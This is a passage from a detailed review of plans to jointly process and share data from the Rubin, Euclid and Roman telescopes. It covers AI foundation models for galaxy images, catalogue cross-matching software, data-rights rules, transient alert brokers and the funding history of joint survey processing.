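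The Multimodal Universe also simplifies the description of each image. Its standard fields give the width of the PSF but not its shape, so they omit the slight elongation that contributes to the additive shear error *c*. They also give the noise in each pixel but not the correlations that resampling creates between the errors of neighbouring pixels. These omissions would matter a great deal for measuring shear, though they hardly matter for sorting galaxies into spirals and ellipticals.

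### How the models learn

Most foundation models first learn from unlabeled data. Software hides part of the data, such as a patch of an image, and the model predicts it from the rest. After each attempt, the software adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. To predict well, the model has to learn regularities, such as how a galaxy's brightness in one filter relates to its brightness in the others.

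The model's useful output is the embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that summarises each object. Researchers can train a much smaller network, called a head, to predict redshifts or galaxy types from the embeddings. The head needs labelled examples, but far fewer than a model trained from scratch.

Contrastive learning is an alternative to hiding data. It trains the model to produce similar embeddings for two views of the same object and dissimilar embeddings for different objects. *AstroCLIP* (Parker, Lanusse and colleagues, 2023) used this method to connect images of galaxies with their spectra.

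#### AstroCLIP, step by step

They started with an image encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings, and trained it on 76 million galaxy images from the Legacy Surveys. The software cut several crops from each image, then rotated some, blurred some and added noise to others. They trained the encoder to give all the crops of one galaxy similar embeddings and to fill in hidden patches.

A separate encoder handled spectra from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona. The software blanked out six stretches of each spectrum, and the encoder learnt to predict the missing values.

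At this point the two sets of embeddings had nothing to do with each other. To align them, Parker and colleagues used 197,632 galaxies with both an image and a spectrum, keeping a tenth of them for testing. The software took 1,024 galaxies at a time and compared every image with every spectrum. For image *i*, the probability that the model assigns to the correct spectrum is

*p*_i = exp(*s*_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(*s*_ij/τ)

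where *s*_ij is the similarity between image *i* and spectrum *j*, and τ controls how sharply the model favours the best match. Training reduces the average of −ln *p*_i. Suppose there are only three galaxies, τ is 0.5, and the first image has similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to the three spectra. The three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1, so *p* is 6.05/8.27, or 0.73, and the penalty is 0.31. A random guess would give a *p* of one-third and a penalty of 1.10. Repeated adjustments move the image and spectrum of the same galaxy towards the same place, described by 512 numbers.

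The table shows how well several methods predicted four properties of galaxies. The score, *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average value. Metallicity is the share of elements heavier than helium. For the AstroCLIP rows, the software predicted each galaxy's properties from the known values of the galaxies with the most similar embeddings.

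| Method | Mass of stars | Metallicity | Age | Star formation relative to mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness in three filters | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Network trained on images for this task | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| AstroCLIP images, before alignment | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| AstroCLIP images, after alignment | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| AstroCLIP spectra, after alignment | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

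Matching or beating a purpose-built network was a notable result in 2023. But alignment mostly rearranged information that the image encoder had already extracted. With a small trained head, the score for star formation was 0.40 before alignment and 0.42 after. Alignment also removed some detail from the spectra, since their score for metallicity with a trained head fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Three brightness measurements predicted age as well as the whole image did. The test galaxies came from DESI's survey of bright galaxies, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work on the faint galaxies that make up most of Rubin's catalogue.

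Larger models have overtaken AstroCLIP. Aubourg and colleagues single out AION-1, a 2025 model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Its training data include more than 200 million observations of stars and galaxies from five surveys. It converts images, spectra and single measurements into a common code, then learns by predicting hidden parts of that code. A related tool, AION-Search, lets astronomers search 140 million galaxy images using a written description.

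### JAISP, a joint model of Rubin and Euclid

Hemmati and colleagues have built the model closest to those the proposal describes. Their model, JAISP, has only about 9 million parameters, far fewer than AION-1, but it works directly on overlapping Rubin and Euclid images. They trained it on 790 image tiles from one small field, each in ten bands (six from Rubin and four from Euclid). The Rubin images came from the observatory's early test camera, and stars in them are about one arcsecond wide.

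One branch of the network processes Rubin's images, at 0.2 arcseconds per pixel, and another processes Euclid's, at 0.1. The network then combines all ten bands on a common grid. During training, the software hides one band and the network predicts it from the other nine. Pixels that contain objects count for more in the scoring because most of any image is blank sky. Training took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor. Hemmati and colleagues then froze the network and trained separate heads to find objects and measure their positions.

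The team tried several designs before this one. The first used contrastive learning to match cut-outs from the two telescopes, much as AstroCLIP matches images with spectra. It failed because the cut-outs were mostly blank sky. A later version compared features across whole tiles, but a simple conventional network performed better. The project only began to work when the model had to predict actual pixels, which required it to track exactly where things were. AstroCLIP doesn't need that precision because it summarises one galaxy at a time.

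#### Detection and positions

In areas of sky not used for training, JAISP found 93% of the objects in Euclid's catalogue, and 95% of its detections were in the catalogue. Conventional software produced both the training labels and the benchmark, so these figures measure how closely JAISP's detections match that software's. If JAISP detected a real galaxy that was missing from Euclid's catalogue, the detection would count as a mistake.

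A better test is to insert objects of known brightness into the images. With all ten bands, the detector found objects 0.45 magnitudes (about a third) fainter than with Euclid's visible band alone. Most of this useful gain could come simply from having more data, since adding a second, equally deep image would in principle gain 0.38 magnitudes without any AI. A fair test would compare the detector with a conventional search of all ten bands.

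The results for positions are more striking. When software measures the same faint galaxies separately in Rubin and Euclid images, the positions typically differ by about 50 milliarcseconds, mostly because of noise. JAISP reduced the difference to between 14 and 17. Hemmati and colleagues also inserted faint objects at known positions, and JAISP located them to within 19 milliarcseconds, compared with about 50 for a conventional method. This suggests that the model had not just learnt to copy Euclid's positions, errors included.

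They also found that the two surveys disagreed by 9 to 10 milliarcseconds in a smooth pattern, although both had aligned their images to Gaia's stars. Two different fitting methods found the same pattern. Misalignment of about that size caused the 6% error in the example of two blended stars. JAISP's correction reduced the disagreement to about 1.5 milliarcseconds. These results are practical evidence for the common calibration that Rau and colleagues want.

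Hemmati and colleagues then applied the finished model, without retraining, to a new field, Euclid Deep Field South. It detected 93.4% of the catalogued objects there, and 93.1% of its detections were in the catalogue, nearly the same as before. The images came from the same cameras, and the field is far less crowded with stars than the plane of the Milky Way.

#### Adding Roman

Roman would become a third branch of the model. Training it would require only public images that overlap Rubin's and Euclid's, with no labels or simulations. Hemmati and colleagues expect this to take hours of computing. Roman's 0.11-arcsecond pixels would also give the model sharp infrared images. The model currently uses Euclid infrared images that other software has resampled to smaller pixels, which introduced position errors of about 3 milliarcseconds.

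JAISP doesn't yet make the measurements that weak lensing needs, though heads for brightness, shapes and redshifts are in preparation. Hemmati and colleagues expect AI to work alongside conventional pipelines, which took decades to develop.

### Separating the galaxy from the camera

Rau and colleagues write that models can learn to separate instrument effects from physical signals, citing *Causal Foundation Models* (Audenaert, Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2025). That paper uses two encoders, one for the star and one for the instrument. Each training example has three records of brightness over time: one of a star, one of the same star from another instrument, and one of a different star from the first instrument. The star encoder learns what the first two records share, and the instrument encoder learns what the first and third share.

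The star encoder's embeddings predicted a star's main property as well as an ordinary model's did, using a tenth as many labelled examples. Some information about the star also leaked into the instrument encoder. But the test used 40,000 simulated brightness records, in which the instruments distorted the signal according to a simple formula, so by itself it is weak evidence for a claim about real images from three telescopes.

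Mercader-Perez and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, have since provided better evidence by applying the idea to the 100,000 real galaxies with images from both the Legacy Surveys and Hyper Suprime-Cam. Their model predicts a galaxy's Hyper Suprime-Cam image using two encoders. One receives the galaxy's Legacy Surveys image, and the other receives Hyper Suprime-Cam images of up to five other galaxies nearby on the sky, which have similar blur and noise. A third network combines the two embeddings to generate the predicted image. Neither encoder receives the target image, so the model has to get information about the galaxy from its Legacy Surveys image and about the camera's effects from the other galaxies' images.

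They then ranked the galaxies by how unusual their embeddings were. The galaxy encoder's top twelve included mergers and disturbed galaxies, and showed no visible camera faults. AION-1's top twelve included saturated pixels, coloured bands and patches of noise. Aubourg and colleagues had described AION-1's embeddings as "survey-invariant", which seems too generous. The embeddings may carry over well from one survey to another and still contain a lot of information about the camera. However, twelve images is a small sample, and Mercader-Perez and colleagues were comparing AION-1 with their own model.

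In their experiments, the model needed only 1,000 matched galaxies to achieve 81% of the full improvement in predicting galaxies' physical properties, but the same number gave only 27–34% of the improvement for instrument properties such as blur and depth. A model can therefore learn a lot about galaxies from a small overlap, while millions more matched galaxies are mainly useful for learning about the cameras. That favours a large joint training set, since the surveys most need to control camera effects.

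The method may not transfer easily to Rubin and Roman. The two surveys in the test used similar filters, so differences between their images usually came from the cameras. Rubin and Roman mostly observe at different wavelengths, and a galaxy can look different from one wavelength to another. A model could remove that real difference as if it were a camera effect. Mercader-Perez and colleagues have not tested this case.

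### Uncertainty and unfamiliar galaxies

Cosmologists need to know how wrong each estimate could be, and neural networks often estimate this uncertainty poorly. Astronomers can check the stated errors of photometric redshifts against spectra. If the software gives each galaxy a range that should contain its true redshift 68% of the time, about 68% of the true values should fall within their ranges. With a thousand spectra, astronomers can measure that share to within about 1.5 percentage points, but they would expect only one example of an error that affects one galaxy in a thousand. Aubourg and colleagues warn that searches for anomalies are especially vulnerable because they depend on such rare cases.

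A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. This can reveal errors that come from chance in the training, but not those that come from faulty training data, because all the networks learn the same mistake and agree on the wrong answer.

For redshifts, the main problem is that astronomers have spectra mostly for bright galaxies. Rubin's dark energy collaboration wants the average redshift of each group of galaxies to be accurate to 0.002 × (1 + *z*) in the first year's data. If single estimates scatter by 0.05 × (1 + *z*), about 625 spectra per group would be enough to check this, since 0.05/√625 is 0.002. Astronomers have far more spectra than that, but even hundreds of thousands of spectra of bright galaxies would be little help in checking the estimates for faint ones.

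Astronomers can partly solve this problem by sorting galaxies by colour, giving more weight to the rare spectra that resemble the faint sample, and discarding galaxies unlike any that have spectra. Another method groups galaxies by how likely they were to get a spectrum, then trains a separate model for each group. According to Aubourg and colleagues, this method improved redshift calibration by about a factor of two in data from the Kilo-Degree Survey. Neither method helps where there are no spectra.

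Aubourg and colleagues hope that foundation models will ease the problem, because they can also be trained on unlabelled images of faint galaxies. This is only partly convincing, because even if such a model may produce good embeddings for faint galaxies, the head that turns them into redshifts still has to be trained on galaxies with spectra. AstroCLIP, for example, had 76 million images but fewer than 200,000 matching spectra.

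Simulations can fill gaps, but few researchers have directly tested inference methods trained on simulations with real data, according to the white paper. In one study it cites, networks that looked for clumps of dark matter in images of strong lenses could give badly biased answers when the test images differed from the training images.

Another risk of a shared model is that one fault could affect measurements of lensing, redshifts and supernovae in related ways if they all start from the same embeddings. Agreement between them would then be weaker evidence that they are correct. Agreement between telescopes would also be weaker evidence if the model has learnt from all of them. Aubourg and colleagues list the independence of experiments among the problems that shared models raise. They still recommend a shared model, but with tougher tests than are usual in industry, such as checking the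 worst-performing group of galaxies instead of the average.

### Sharpened images

A model that can predict one telescope's image from another's can also make a blurred image look sharp. Mercader-Perez and colleagues generated Hyper Suprime-Cam versions of Legacy images, with finer detail and less noise than the originals. Their model can strengthen features that are barely visible in the original, but any detail it adds that left no trace there is a guess based on other galaxies.

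The model can generate several versions of the same galaxy. If a faint arc appears in only some of them, astronomers know to distrust it. But an arc that appears in every version could still be an artifact of the model's training.

To test the images, Mercader-Perez and colleagues trained a separate network to measure how elongated galaxies are. It scored an *R*² of 0.82 on real images and 0.81 on generated ones. They conclude that generated images "can serve as drop-in replacements for real data". That may be true for studies of galaxy types, but the test is much too coarse for weak lensing. If every generated galaxy were 2% too round and nothing else were wrong, *R*² would fall by only 0.0004, too little to notice. The measured shear would be about 2% too low, nearly seven times Rubin's limit of 0.3%.

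Elsewhere, the paper more carefully describes the generated images as predictions that help astronomers choose what to observe next. An astronomer could generate sharp images of a million possible lenses, then look at the most promising ones with a better telescope. A false arc in a generated image would then waste some observing time but would not enter the results. For measurements, it is safer to fit a model of the scene to the original pixels, as scarlet2 does, because the real data then limit what the network can add.

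### The comparisons with ImageNet and AlphaFold

Rau and colleagues support their request with two examples. ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people labelled by content, became the standard test for image recognition in the 2010s. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learnt from nearly fifty years of laboratory measurements in one public archive. In both cases, they write, the data came before the models, and astronomy has yet to build an equivalent collection.

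The ImageNet comparison holds best for benchmarks. A shared test with a clear score attracts people who know little about the subject. Aubourg and colleagues describe a 2025 competition in which teams estimated properties of the universe from simulated lensing maps. The winners were not specialists in this kind of analysis and used a system of AI agents called CMBAgent. A team of experts working without AI came second.

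Some evidence also suggests that astronomical training data are worth collecting. Angeloudi and colleagues report that one type of network sorted galaxies into ten classes with 75.6% accuracy with no earlier training, 83.9% after training on ImageNet's photographs, and 89.3% after training on galaxies that volunteers had classified. Ordinary photographs therefore provided about 60% of the gain. The galaxy images provided the rest, partly because their labels were similar to those in the test.

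Some errors that are acceptable in image recognition are not acceptable in cosmology. A program that labels 95% of photographs correctly is useful, and its mistakes have little effect on the other labels. In cosmology, a benchmark that scored only typical accuracy could miss a small shear error shared by every galaxy, and so give high scores to the wrong models.

Training a model to estimate redshifts is similar to training AlphaFold. Laboratories had independently measured the shapes of many proteins, so researchers could train on some of those measurements and test against others they had held back. Spectra provide the equivalent measurements for photometric redshifts, and Aubourg and colleagues expect DESI's second data release to include 18.7 million of them in the area that overlaps Rubin's survey. No comparable set of true values exists for shear or for the light of each galaxy in a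 blend. Roman's images can show that a Rubin source is two galaxies, but they can't show how bright each one is in Rubin's filters. Astronomers depend on simulations such as OpenUniverse2024 for these true values, so they inherit the simulations' errors.

Researchers have already built models without a shared training set. AstroCLIP appeared a year before the Multimodal Universe, and Hemmati and colleagues built JAISP from public images. But researchers lack a reliable way to tell whether a model's colours, shapes and distances are good enough, so the benchmarks and checked measurements may be more useful than the number of images.

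Testing the models is also difficult because there is only one sky. Cosmologists eventually want to use every galaxy in the survey, which leaves none for an untouched final test, whereas ImageNet's creators could collect more photographs for a new one. Aubourg and colleagues list this as an open problem. Hemmati and colleagues dealt with it on a small scale by keeping Euclid Deep Field South out of JAISP's training. A shared training set could reserve fields in the same way, but the three projects would have to agree on which ones before anyone trained a large model on the data.

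## Giving researchers access and acting on alerts

The shared training set would contain billions of matched images, and each one currently takes a lot of work to assemble. Suppose Roman's survey is under way and a researcher wants images of one galaxy from all three telescopes, each covering a square 10 arcseconds wide. The Rubin images are on the Rubin Science Platform, the Euclid images are in an archive run by the European Space Agency (ESA), and the Roman images are on the Roman Research Nexus. Each has its own login and formats.

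The squares are 50 pixels wide from Rubin, 100 from Euclid's visible camera and 91 from Roman. The surveys have no common identifier, so the researcher then has to find the galaxy's entry in each catalogue, and also collect a PSF, a mask and a noise map for every image. These steps are manageable for one galaxy but not for a million. Rau and colleagues point out that IRSA's tutorials already teach people to do these steps with simulated Rubin and Roman images, one dataset at a time.

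Under the proposal, a researcher's software would send a position and a size to a single interface, which would fetch the images from each archive and return them in the same layout, with their masks, PSFs and provenance. A second layer would put the positions and brightnesses on a common scale. Software can already query individual archives through standards that the International Virtual Observatory Alliance maintains, so the main thing missing is the layer that joins them.

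### Leaving the data where they are

The archives are too big to copy for every user. *Using LSDB to enable large-scale catalog distribution, cross-matching, and analytics* (Caplar, Beebe and colleagues, 2025) puts Rubin's raw data at about 60 petabytes, or 60,000 terabytes. At 10 gigabits per second, copying that much data would take about 18 months. By contrast, the images of a single galaxy come to less than a megabyte, even with masks and noise maps.

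*Rubin-Euclid Derived Data Products* recommended hosting the Rubin and Euclid data together, with computers alongside, while Rau and colleagues call moving the archives to one place "neither realistic nor necessary". The better choice depends on the task. Rubin's coadds of the 5,000 square degrees it will share with Roman contain about 10 trillion pixels, or 40 terabytes at four bytes each. The same connection could carry them in nine hours, but the individual exposures would take about seven weeks. A computing centre could therefore fetch the coadds as needed, but anyone fitting all the separate exposures would do better to run the analysis where the data are stored.

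A team preparing for Roman's main imaging survey already works this way with simulated data. It downloads images from the cloud, processes them at a university and sends the results back for archiving.

### Matching a billion objects

The simplest way to match two catalogues of a billion objects each is to compare every object in one with every object in the other. That takes 10¹⁸ comparisons, or about 32 years at a billion a second. Nearly all of them are unnecessary because the two objects are far apart on the sky.

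The Hierarchical Adaptive Tiling Scheme (HATS) stores catalogues in a way that avoids this waste. It divides the sky into tiles of equal area, then splits any tile with more objects than a set limit into four, repeating this until every tile is below the limit. If the limit is a million, a tile with 10 million stars becomes four tiles of about 2.5 million, then 16 of about 625,000. The plane of the Milky Way ends up with many small tiles and emptier regions with a few large ones. The files are similar in size, so processors working on different tiles finish at about the same time.

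To match two catalogues, the software only has to compare tiles that cover the same sky. With a million objects in a tile, a search that halves the number of candidates at each step needs about 20 steps per object. A billion objects then need about 20 billion steps, which is a modest job for a modern computer. *AXS* (2019), which describes an earlier system, notes that matching is harder than it looks once a catalogue is split into pieces. For example, an object near the edge of a tile may have its match in the next one, so HATS can also store a margin of objects from the neighbouring tiles. HATS also stores each column separately, so a program that needs only positions can read just those.

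LSDB is the software that works with these files. In a test on data from the Zwicky Transient Facility, it searched a billion records of changing brightness for repeating patterns in two hours on seven nodes of a supercomputer, or about 20,000 records per second on each node. Caplar and colleagues give no speed for matching, though it should need less calculation per object than this search. *Variability-finding in Rubin Data Preview 1 with LSDB* (2025) used the software to look for flares and periodic stars in real Rubin data. The preview was equivalent to about one hour of the main survey, according to Blum (2026). The full survey should record some 30 trillion detections of 40 billion objects.

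Rau and colleagues want Roman's catalogues to be available in HATS from the start. Two of them, Andy Connolly and Rachel Mandelbaum, helped to develop the format, but the Space Telescope Science Institute and IPAC, two of the main US archive centres, have also worked with the developers to put large catalogues online in it. HATS won't make the matches more reliable, however. Where stars are as crowded as in the plane of the Milky Way, LSDB would be very fast but would still produce ambiguous matches.

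### Who may see what, and when

A common interface would still have to follow each survey's rules.

| Data | Who may use them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin alerts | Anyone | Almost immediately, through alert brokers |
| Rubin's nightly images | People with Rubin data rights | After 80 hours, with exclusive use for two years |
| Rubin's annual data releases | People with Rubin data rights | On release, with exclusive use for two years |
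| Euclid images and catalogues | The Euclid Consortium, then anyone | The public gains access at each data release |
| Roman images and catalogues | Anyone | No period of exclusive use |

Rubin Observatory's data policy gives data rights to scientists and students at US and Chilean institutions, and to named researchers elsewhere whose teams contribute to the project in kind. Those contributions can be uncertain. LSST:UK (2026) reported in March that Britain's long-awaited agreement had stalled because its funding agency did not yet know how much it could commit. British astronomers had to rely on another round of interim data rights.

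After two years, anyone may share and use Rubin's data, but the observatory itself will not give access to people without data rights, so another organisation would have to host a public copy. Until then, a researcher without rights who asked the common interface for a recent image of the galaxy would get the Roman image, perhaps the Euclid one, and nothing from Rubin. This weakens Rau and colleagues' claim that a common interface would "democratize access", at least for the newest data.

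The policy also limits what a combined product can contain. People with data rights may share products made from proprietary data only if nobody could use them to recreate those data. A table of distances should pass this test, but a collection of Rubin images would not. Even if Rubin's first annual release came out in mid-2027, a training set containing its images could not become public until mid-2029. It is less clear how the rule applies to an AI model trained to predict Rubin's images.

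Euclid data for an area of sky are unrestricted once ESA publishes them. Anyone with Rubin data rights can already combine Rubin images with the roughly 2,000 square degrees of Euclid data that became public in November, and Roman's images will be just as easy to use. An ESA memo (2023) allows unpublished Euclid data to be shared only by mutual agreement.

### The agreement between Rubin and Euclid

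In April 2020, Rubin Observatory and the Euclid Consortium said in a joint statement that they could make and share combined products only under a collaborative agreement. They then appointed a working group of 13 scientists from each side, which recommended 63 products in *Rubin-Euclid Derived Data Products*.

For the simplest of the main catalogues, each team would send the other a list of positions and receive brightnesses measured in the other's images, without exchanging the images themselves. A more ambitious version would bring both sets of images together for forced photometry, and the most ambitious would separate blended objects using all the pixels. The group also wanted products for transients to be ready within about 24 hours.

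Each team wanted to protect its own advantage: depth for Rubin and sharpness for Euclid. The group therefore proposed releasing measurements only for objects that both surveys had detected at five times the noise or better, in three Rubin filters and three Euclid ones. This rule would discard some of the main gains from combining the data. The shared catalogue would omit galaxies detectable only in the combined images, as well as very cool stars and distant supernovae missing from Rubin's images.

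For special cases like these, the group recommended exchanging small cut-out images. The service would deliver each image once, for an approved purpose, and would not keep a general collection. This is a reasonable compromise between two teams that want to publish their own discoveries first, but it means many people could not reuse the images as a shared training set.

The exception is Euclid Deep Field South, where the group recommended sharing all the images openly over 23 square degrees. The two projects agreed to share data there in a memorandum dated 31 January 2023. ESA's *Euclid Science Team Public Documents* notes that any Euclid data Rubin receives early under this agreement must become public at the same time. Rubin's scheduling committee also backed repeated observations of the field, according to Rubin Observatory's *SCOC endorsement of Euclid Deep Field South observations*.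 These decisions make the field the easiest place for the trial that Rau and colleagues suggest.

Progress has been slower on the remaining overlap of about 9,000 square degrees. In December 2023 the projects appointed a second group of 14 scientists to plan the work. In *Euclid/Rubin Derived Data Product Implementation Working Group*, Jullo described a plan to make one catalogue using all the information and then remove whatever the rules did not allow each side to see. This would give at least the brighter objects the full benefit of joint deblending. The group planned to deliver its final report in February 2026.

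Raichoor (2026) said in June that Rubin would share its coadds for this work. Researchers in Paris and Munich were preparing software to measure Euclid's objects in them. To test it, they planned to insert simulated Euclid galaxies into simulated Rubin exposures and run Rubin's pipeline on them. Neither project seems to have published the final report or a general agreement for the whole overlap, so the sharing rules may still change.

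### The Genesis Mission data service

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, is paying for the shared data service that Mandelbaum leads at Carnegie Mellon University. Her partners are at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California and the University of Washington, which announced the project in July 2026. Connolly is a co-investigator, and François Lanusse of the French national research centre CNRS, another co-author of the call to action, will contribute modelling.

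The service will run at Rubin's US data centre, which SLAC hosts, and on the American Science Cloud, a national system that links supercomputers and data. It extends the programme that produced HATS and LSDB, so it starts with working software. The team also wants the service to support foundation models.

This would meet a large part of the request for common access and some of the request for AI-ready data. But neither the University of Washington nor Carnegie Mellon University mentions joint pixel processing, shared simulations or permanent posts. Their announcements list Rubin, the DESI spectroscopic survey and future cosmic microwave background experiments as data sources, but not Euclid or Roman, and give no budget or completion date. The project should be able to add the two space telescopes later, since the developers of HATS have said they are preparing for both, but it has not publicly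 promised to do so.

### How Rubin reports a change

Because supernovae soon fade, Rubin's software checks each exposure for changes immediately. It removes everything that has stayed the same by subtracting a template made by adding earlier images of the same area. Whatever remains at five times the noise or more triggers an alert. The *Rubin Observatory LSST Transients and Variable Stars Roadmap* (2022) set a target of sending alerts within 60 seconds of the end of the camera's readout. Each alert contains the object's position and brightness, and images about 6 arcseconds across.

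Duffy, Hook and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid*, expect about 10 million alerts a night, or roughly 280 a second over ten hours. Few users could handle that many, so the full stream goes to alert brokers, which sort the alerts and pass on the interesting ones. The 2022 plan was for seven brokers to receive the full stream, and Rubin Observatory's *Data access* now lists nine brokers in all. According to Blum, alert-based science began on 24 February 2026, four months before the main survey.

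Lasair, the British broker, compares each alert's position with existing catalogues. If the position matches a known variable star, the alert is probably that star changing again, while a new point of light beside a galaxy may be a supernova. Astronomers can also set filters, for instance to receive only objects brighter than a certain limit, less than six days old and detected twice. Rubin's staff plan to maintain up to 20 ready-made filters with another broker, ANTARES.

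### Separating real events from artefacts

Many apparent changes are artefacts, such as cosmic rays or the pairs of bright and dark spots that misaligned images leave after subtraction. Surveys usually remove these with neural networks trained on large sets of labelled images. Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025), in *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, tested whether Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, could do this with far fewer examples.

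Gemini received written instructions and 15 examples for each of three surveys. Each example contained a new image, an older one and the difference between them, with an astronomer's explanation of why the object was real or false. Gemini then classified between 2,000 and about 3,200 candidates per survey and explained each decision in words.

| Measure | ATLAS | MeerLICHT | Pan-STARRS |
|---|---|---|---|
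| Correct overall | 91.9% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| Share of real objects accepted | 94.5% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Share of accepted candidates that were real | 88.5% | 87.7% | 95.4% |

The average accuracy was about 93%. Twelve astronomers rated 200 of the explanations above 4 out of 5 on average. When Gemini rated its own explanations, the ones it scored low tended to accompany wrong answers. Stoppa and colleagues raised the accuracy for MeerLICHT to 96.7% by adding some of those difficult cases to the examples.

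However, conventional networks commonly exceed 98% accuracy. In 10 million Rubin alerts, an error rate of 7% would mean 700,000 mistakes, compared with 200,000 at 2%. The reliability of the accepted candidates also depends on the proportion of artefacts. The MeerLICHT figures imply that Gemini classified about 11% of artefacts as real, in a sample where a little under half the objects were real. If only one candidate in ten were real, about half of those it classified as real would be artefacts.

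Gemini was also slow, taking several seconds per candidate compared with milliseconds for a conventional network. At three seconds each, 10 million alerts would take one copy of the model almost a year, so about 350 copies would have to run in parallel to finish within a day. Stoppa and colleagues estimated that this could cost thousands of dollars a night. They suggested having a conventional network sort the alerts first and sending only the interesting or doubtful ones to a language model.

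The study used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, so newer models may well be more accurate and cheaper to run. When the researchers repeated the MeerLICHT test about six months later, accuracy had risen from 93.4% to 96.2% because Google had updated the model under the same name. Such updates mean that astronomers can't exactly reproduce the earlier result and would have to keep rechecking any system that relied on a commercial model. The study also covered only ground-based telescopes, and its examples may not represent every kind of artefact.

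A method that needs only 15 examples would be most useful for a new telescope such as Roman, because astronomers have not yet labelled many of its images.

### Consulting the other telescopes

When a broker has a promising alert, another telescope may already have useful images of the same place. Duffy and colleagues built a prototype that checks Euclid's images automatically. They used alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility because Lasair was not yet processing Rubin's. The system keeps objects in Euclid's survey area that peaked within the past 100 days and excludes known variable stars and active galaxies. If Euclid observed the position at a useful time, the software measures the brightness there and combines it with the ground-based measurements.

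In one case, Euclid had recorded a supernova about three days before any ground-based telescope detected it, which helped determine when the star exploded. Even when Euclid hasn't recorded an event, its sharp images can show which galaxy the event belongs to. But Euclid visits most of its area only once in six years, so it has about a 5% chance of observing any given supernova that stays visible for 100 days. Rubin's alerts will also include objects at least 25 times fainter than those in the test. Euclid does not yet issue its own alerts.

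Roman will have an alert service called RAPID (Roman Alerts Promptly from Image Differencing). Its tasks include subtracting an older image from every new Roman image and promptly issuing a public stream of candidates (*4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper*, 2026). According to *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (2026), there will probably be many false detections at first. A neural network will give each candidate a confidence score, and users can choose their own cut-off. The team is training the network on simulated images, then adapting it to rely on features that simulated and real images share. The team will retrain it once astronomers have labelled enough real detections.

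RAPID will also offer forced photometry, which will let anyone look up how bright a given position was in Roman's earlier images. This could help link Roman to Rubin. For example, Rubin might detect a new point of light that could be a kilonova, the glow from a collision involving a neutron star. Kilonovae redden very quickly, so a broker could learn a great deal by using RAPID to look up the recent infrared brightness at that position. But the service covers only Roman, and Rau and colleagues describe connecting it to Rubin's brokers as a "small, unfunded step".

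The step looks small because brokers already match alerts from Rubin and the Zwicky Transient Facility in real time, and some have begun preparing to include Roman's. At a workshop in June 2026, astronomers also discussed interfaces that would let AI systems query the brokers directly. The remaining questions are mostly about design, such as what a combined alert should contain.

The benefit would be concentrated in a small part of the sky. Roman's main imaging survey will cover at most 28% of Rubin's area, and for most alerts in that part it could supply only an older image of the surroundings. Roman will return to its supernova fields every few days, and Rubin will also often observe the areas containing the deepest of these fields. There, a broker could compare recent measurements from both telescopes.

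### Requesting new observations

If astronomers can't identify an object from existing images, they need new images or a spectrum. They can request these from many telescopes at short notice, but neither Rubin's nor Roman's basic plan includes a way for a Rubin discovery to trigger a Roman observation quickly. Some requests could go through Roman's ordinary procedures for guest observers and urgent targets. NASA has also begun to coordinate urgent observations among its space telescopes through its ACROSS initiative, which Rau and colleagues want to extend to ground-based observatories and other agencies.

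They also ask for faster approval, since the shortest-lived events leave only hours to respond. Rubin should send its alert within about a minute and a broker can sort it soon afterwards, so approval could easily take longer than both earlier steps combined.

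## Who would pay for it and run it

Quick approval is hard partly because no single agency is in charge of all three telescopes. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy fund Rubin, NASA funds Roman, and the European Space Agency leads Euclid. Each project has a list of products it must deliver, and none of the lists includes a catalogue made jointly from all three sets of images. Rau and colleagues describe cross-survey science as an area of "shared interest but diffuse ownership".

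According to Rau and colleagues, missions have sometimes been unable to commit to products that depend on another agency's data. Their clearest example is Roman's default photometric redshifts, which will use Roman's data alone. Roman's main imaging survey works in the infrared. For a galaxy at redshift 0.5, the drop in brightness at 0.4 micrometres appears at 0.6 micrometres, within the range of Rubin's filters but outside that of Roman's survey. The committee that planned Roman's observing time had stressed that the main cosmology programme needs Rubin's measurements.

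That caution is justified. In 2019 astronomers expected Rubin's survey to start in October 2022, but it started in June 2026. If NASA had promised redshifts that needed Rubin's images, it could not have controlled when it delivered them.

### The plan that nobody funded

The request dates back to at least 2015, when *The Whole is Greater than the Sum of the Parts* noted that joint analysis would need money beyond what the three US agencies had budgeted. The paper suggested that members of each project's science team could do the work together.

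*Joint Survey Processing of LSST, Euclid and WFIRST* (Chary, 2019) later proposed a much more detailed plan, called Joint Survey Processing, to the US decadal survey, in which American astronomers advise the agencies on what to fund over the next ten years. LSST and WFIRST are older names for Rubin and Roman. *Joint Survey Processing of Euclid, Rubin and Roman* (Chary, Helou and colleagues, 2020) set out the design.

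A core team would collect each survey's public images, put their positions and brightnesses on a common scale, and measure the objects in them jointly. Astronomers could use the images, catalogues and software through a shared platform. The team would repeat the work about once a year and would aim to publish within three months of a new release from any survey.

The general catalogue would use coadds instead of separate exposures, which would cut computing and storage by a factor of 10 to 100. Chary and colleagues found that this would make errors in the brightness of stars about 10% larger, because the sharpness of ground-based images varies from night to night. That is equivalent to losing about 17% of the exposures. The loss is smaller for galaxies, and the team would go back to the separate exposures for anything that moved or varied.

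Under the plan, the core team's members would come from several institutions, with its management based at one of them. A working group of eight would coordinate the schedules, with a scientist and a technical expert from each of the three telescope projects and from the core team. Managers from all four would meet monthly and report to the agencies every quarter. NASA would fund most of the core team, NSF would pay for much of the research by outside astronomers, and the Department of Energy would provide supercomputers.

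#### Staff and cost

Chary and colleagues estimated that the work would take 204 work-years between 2019 and 2032, with an average of 24 people a year in the five busiest years. The core team would account for 69% of the total, the three projects for 15% and outside researchers for 16%.

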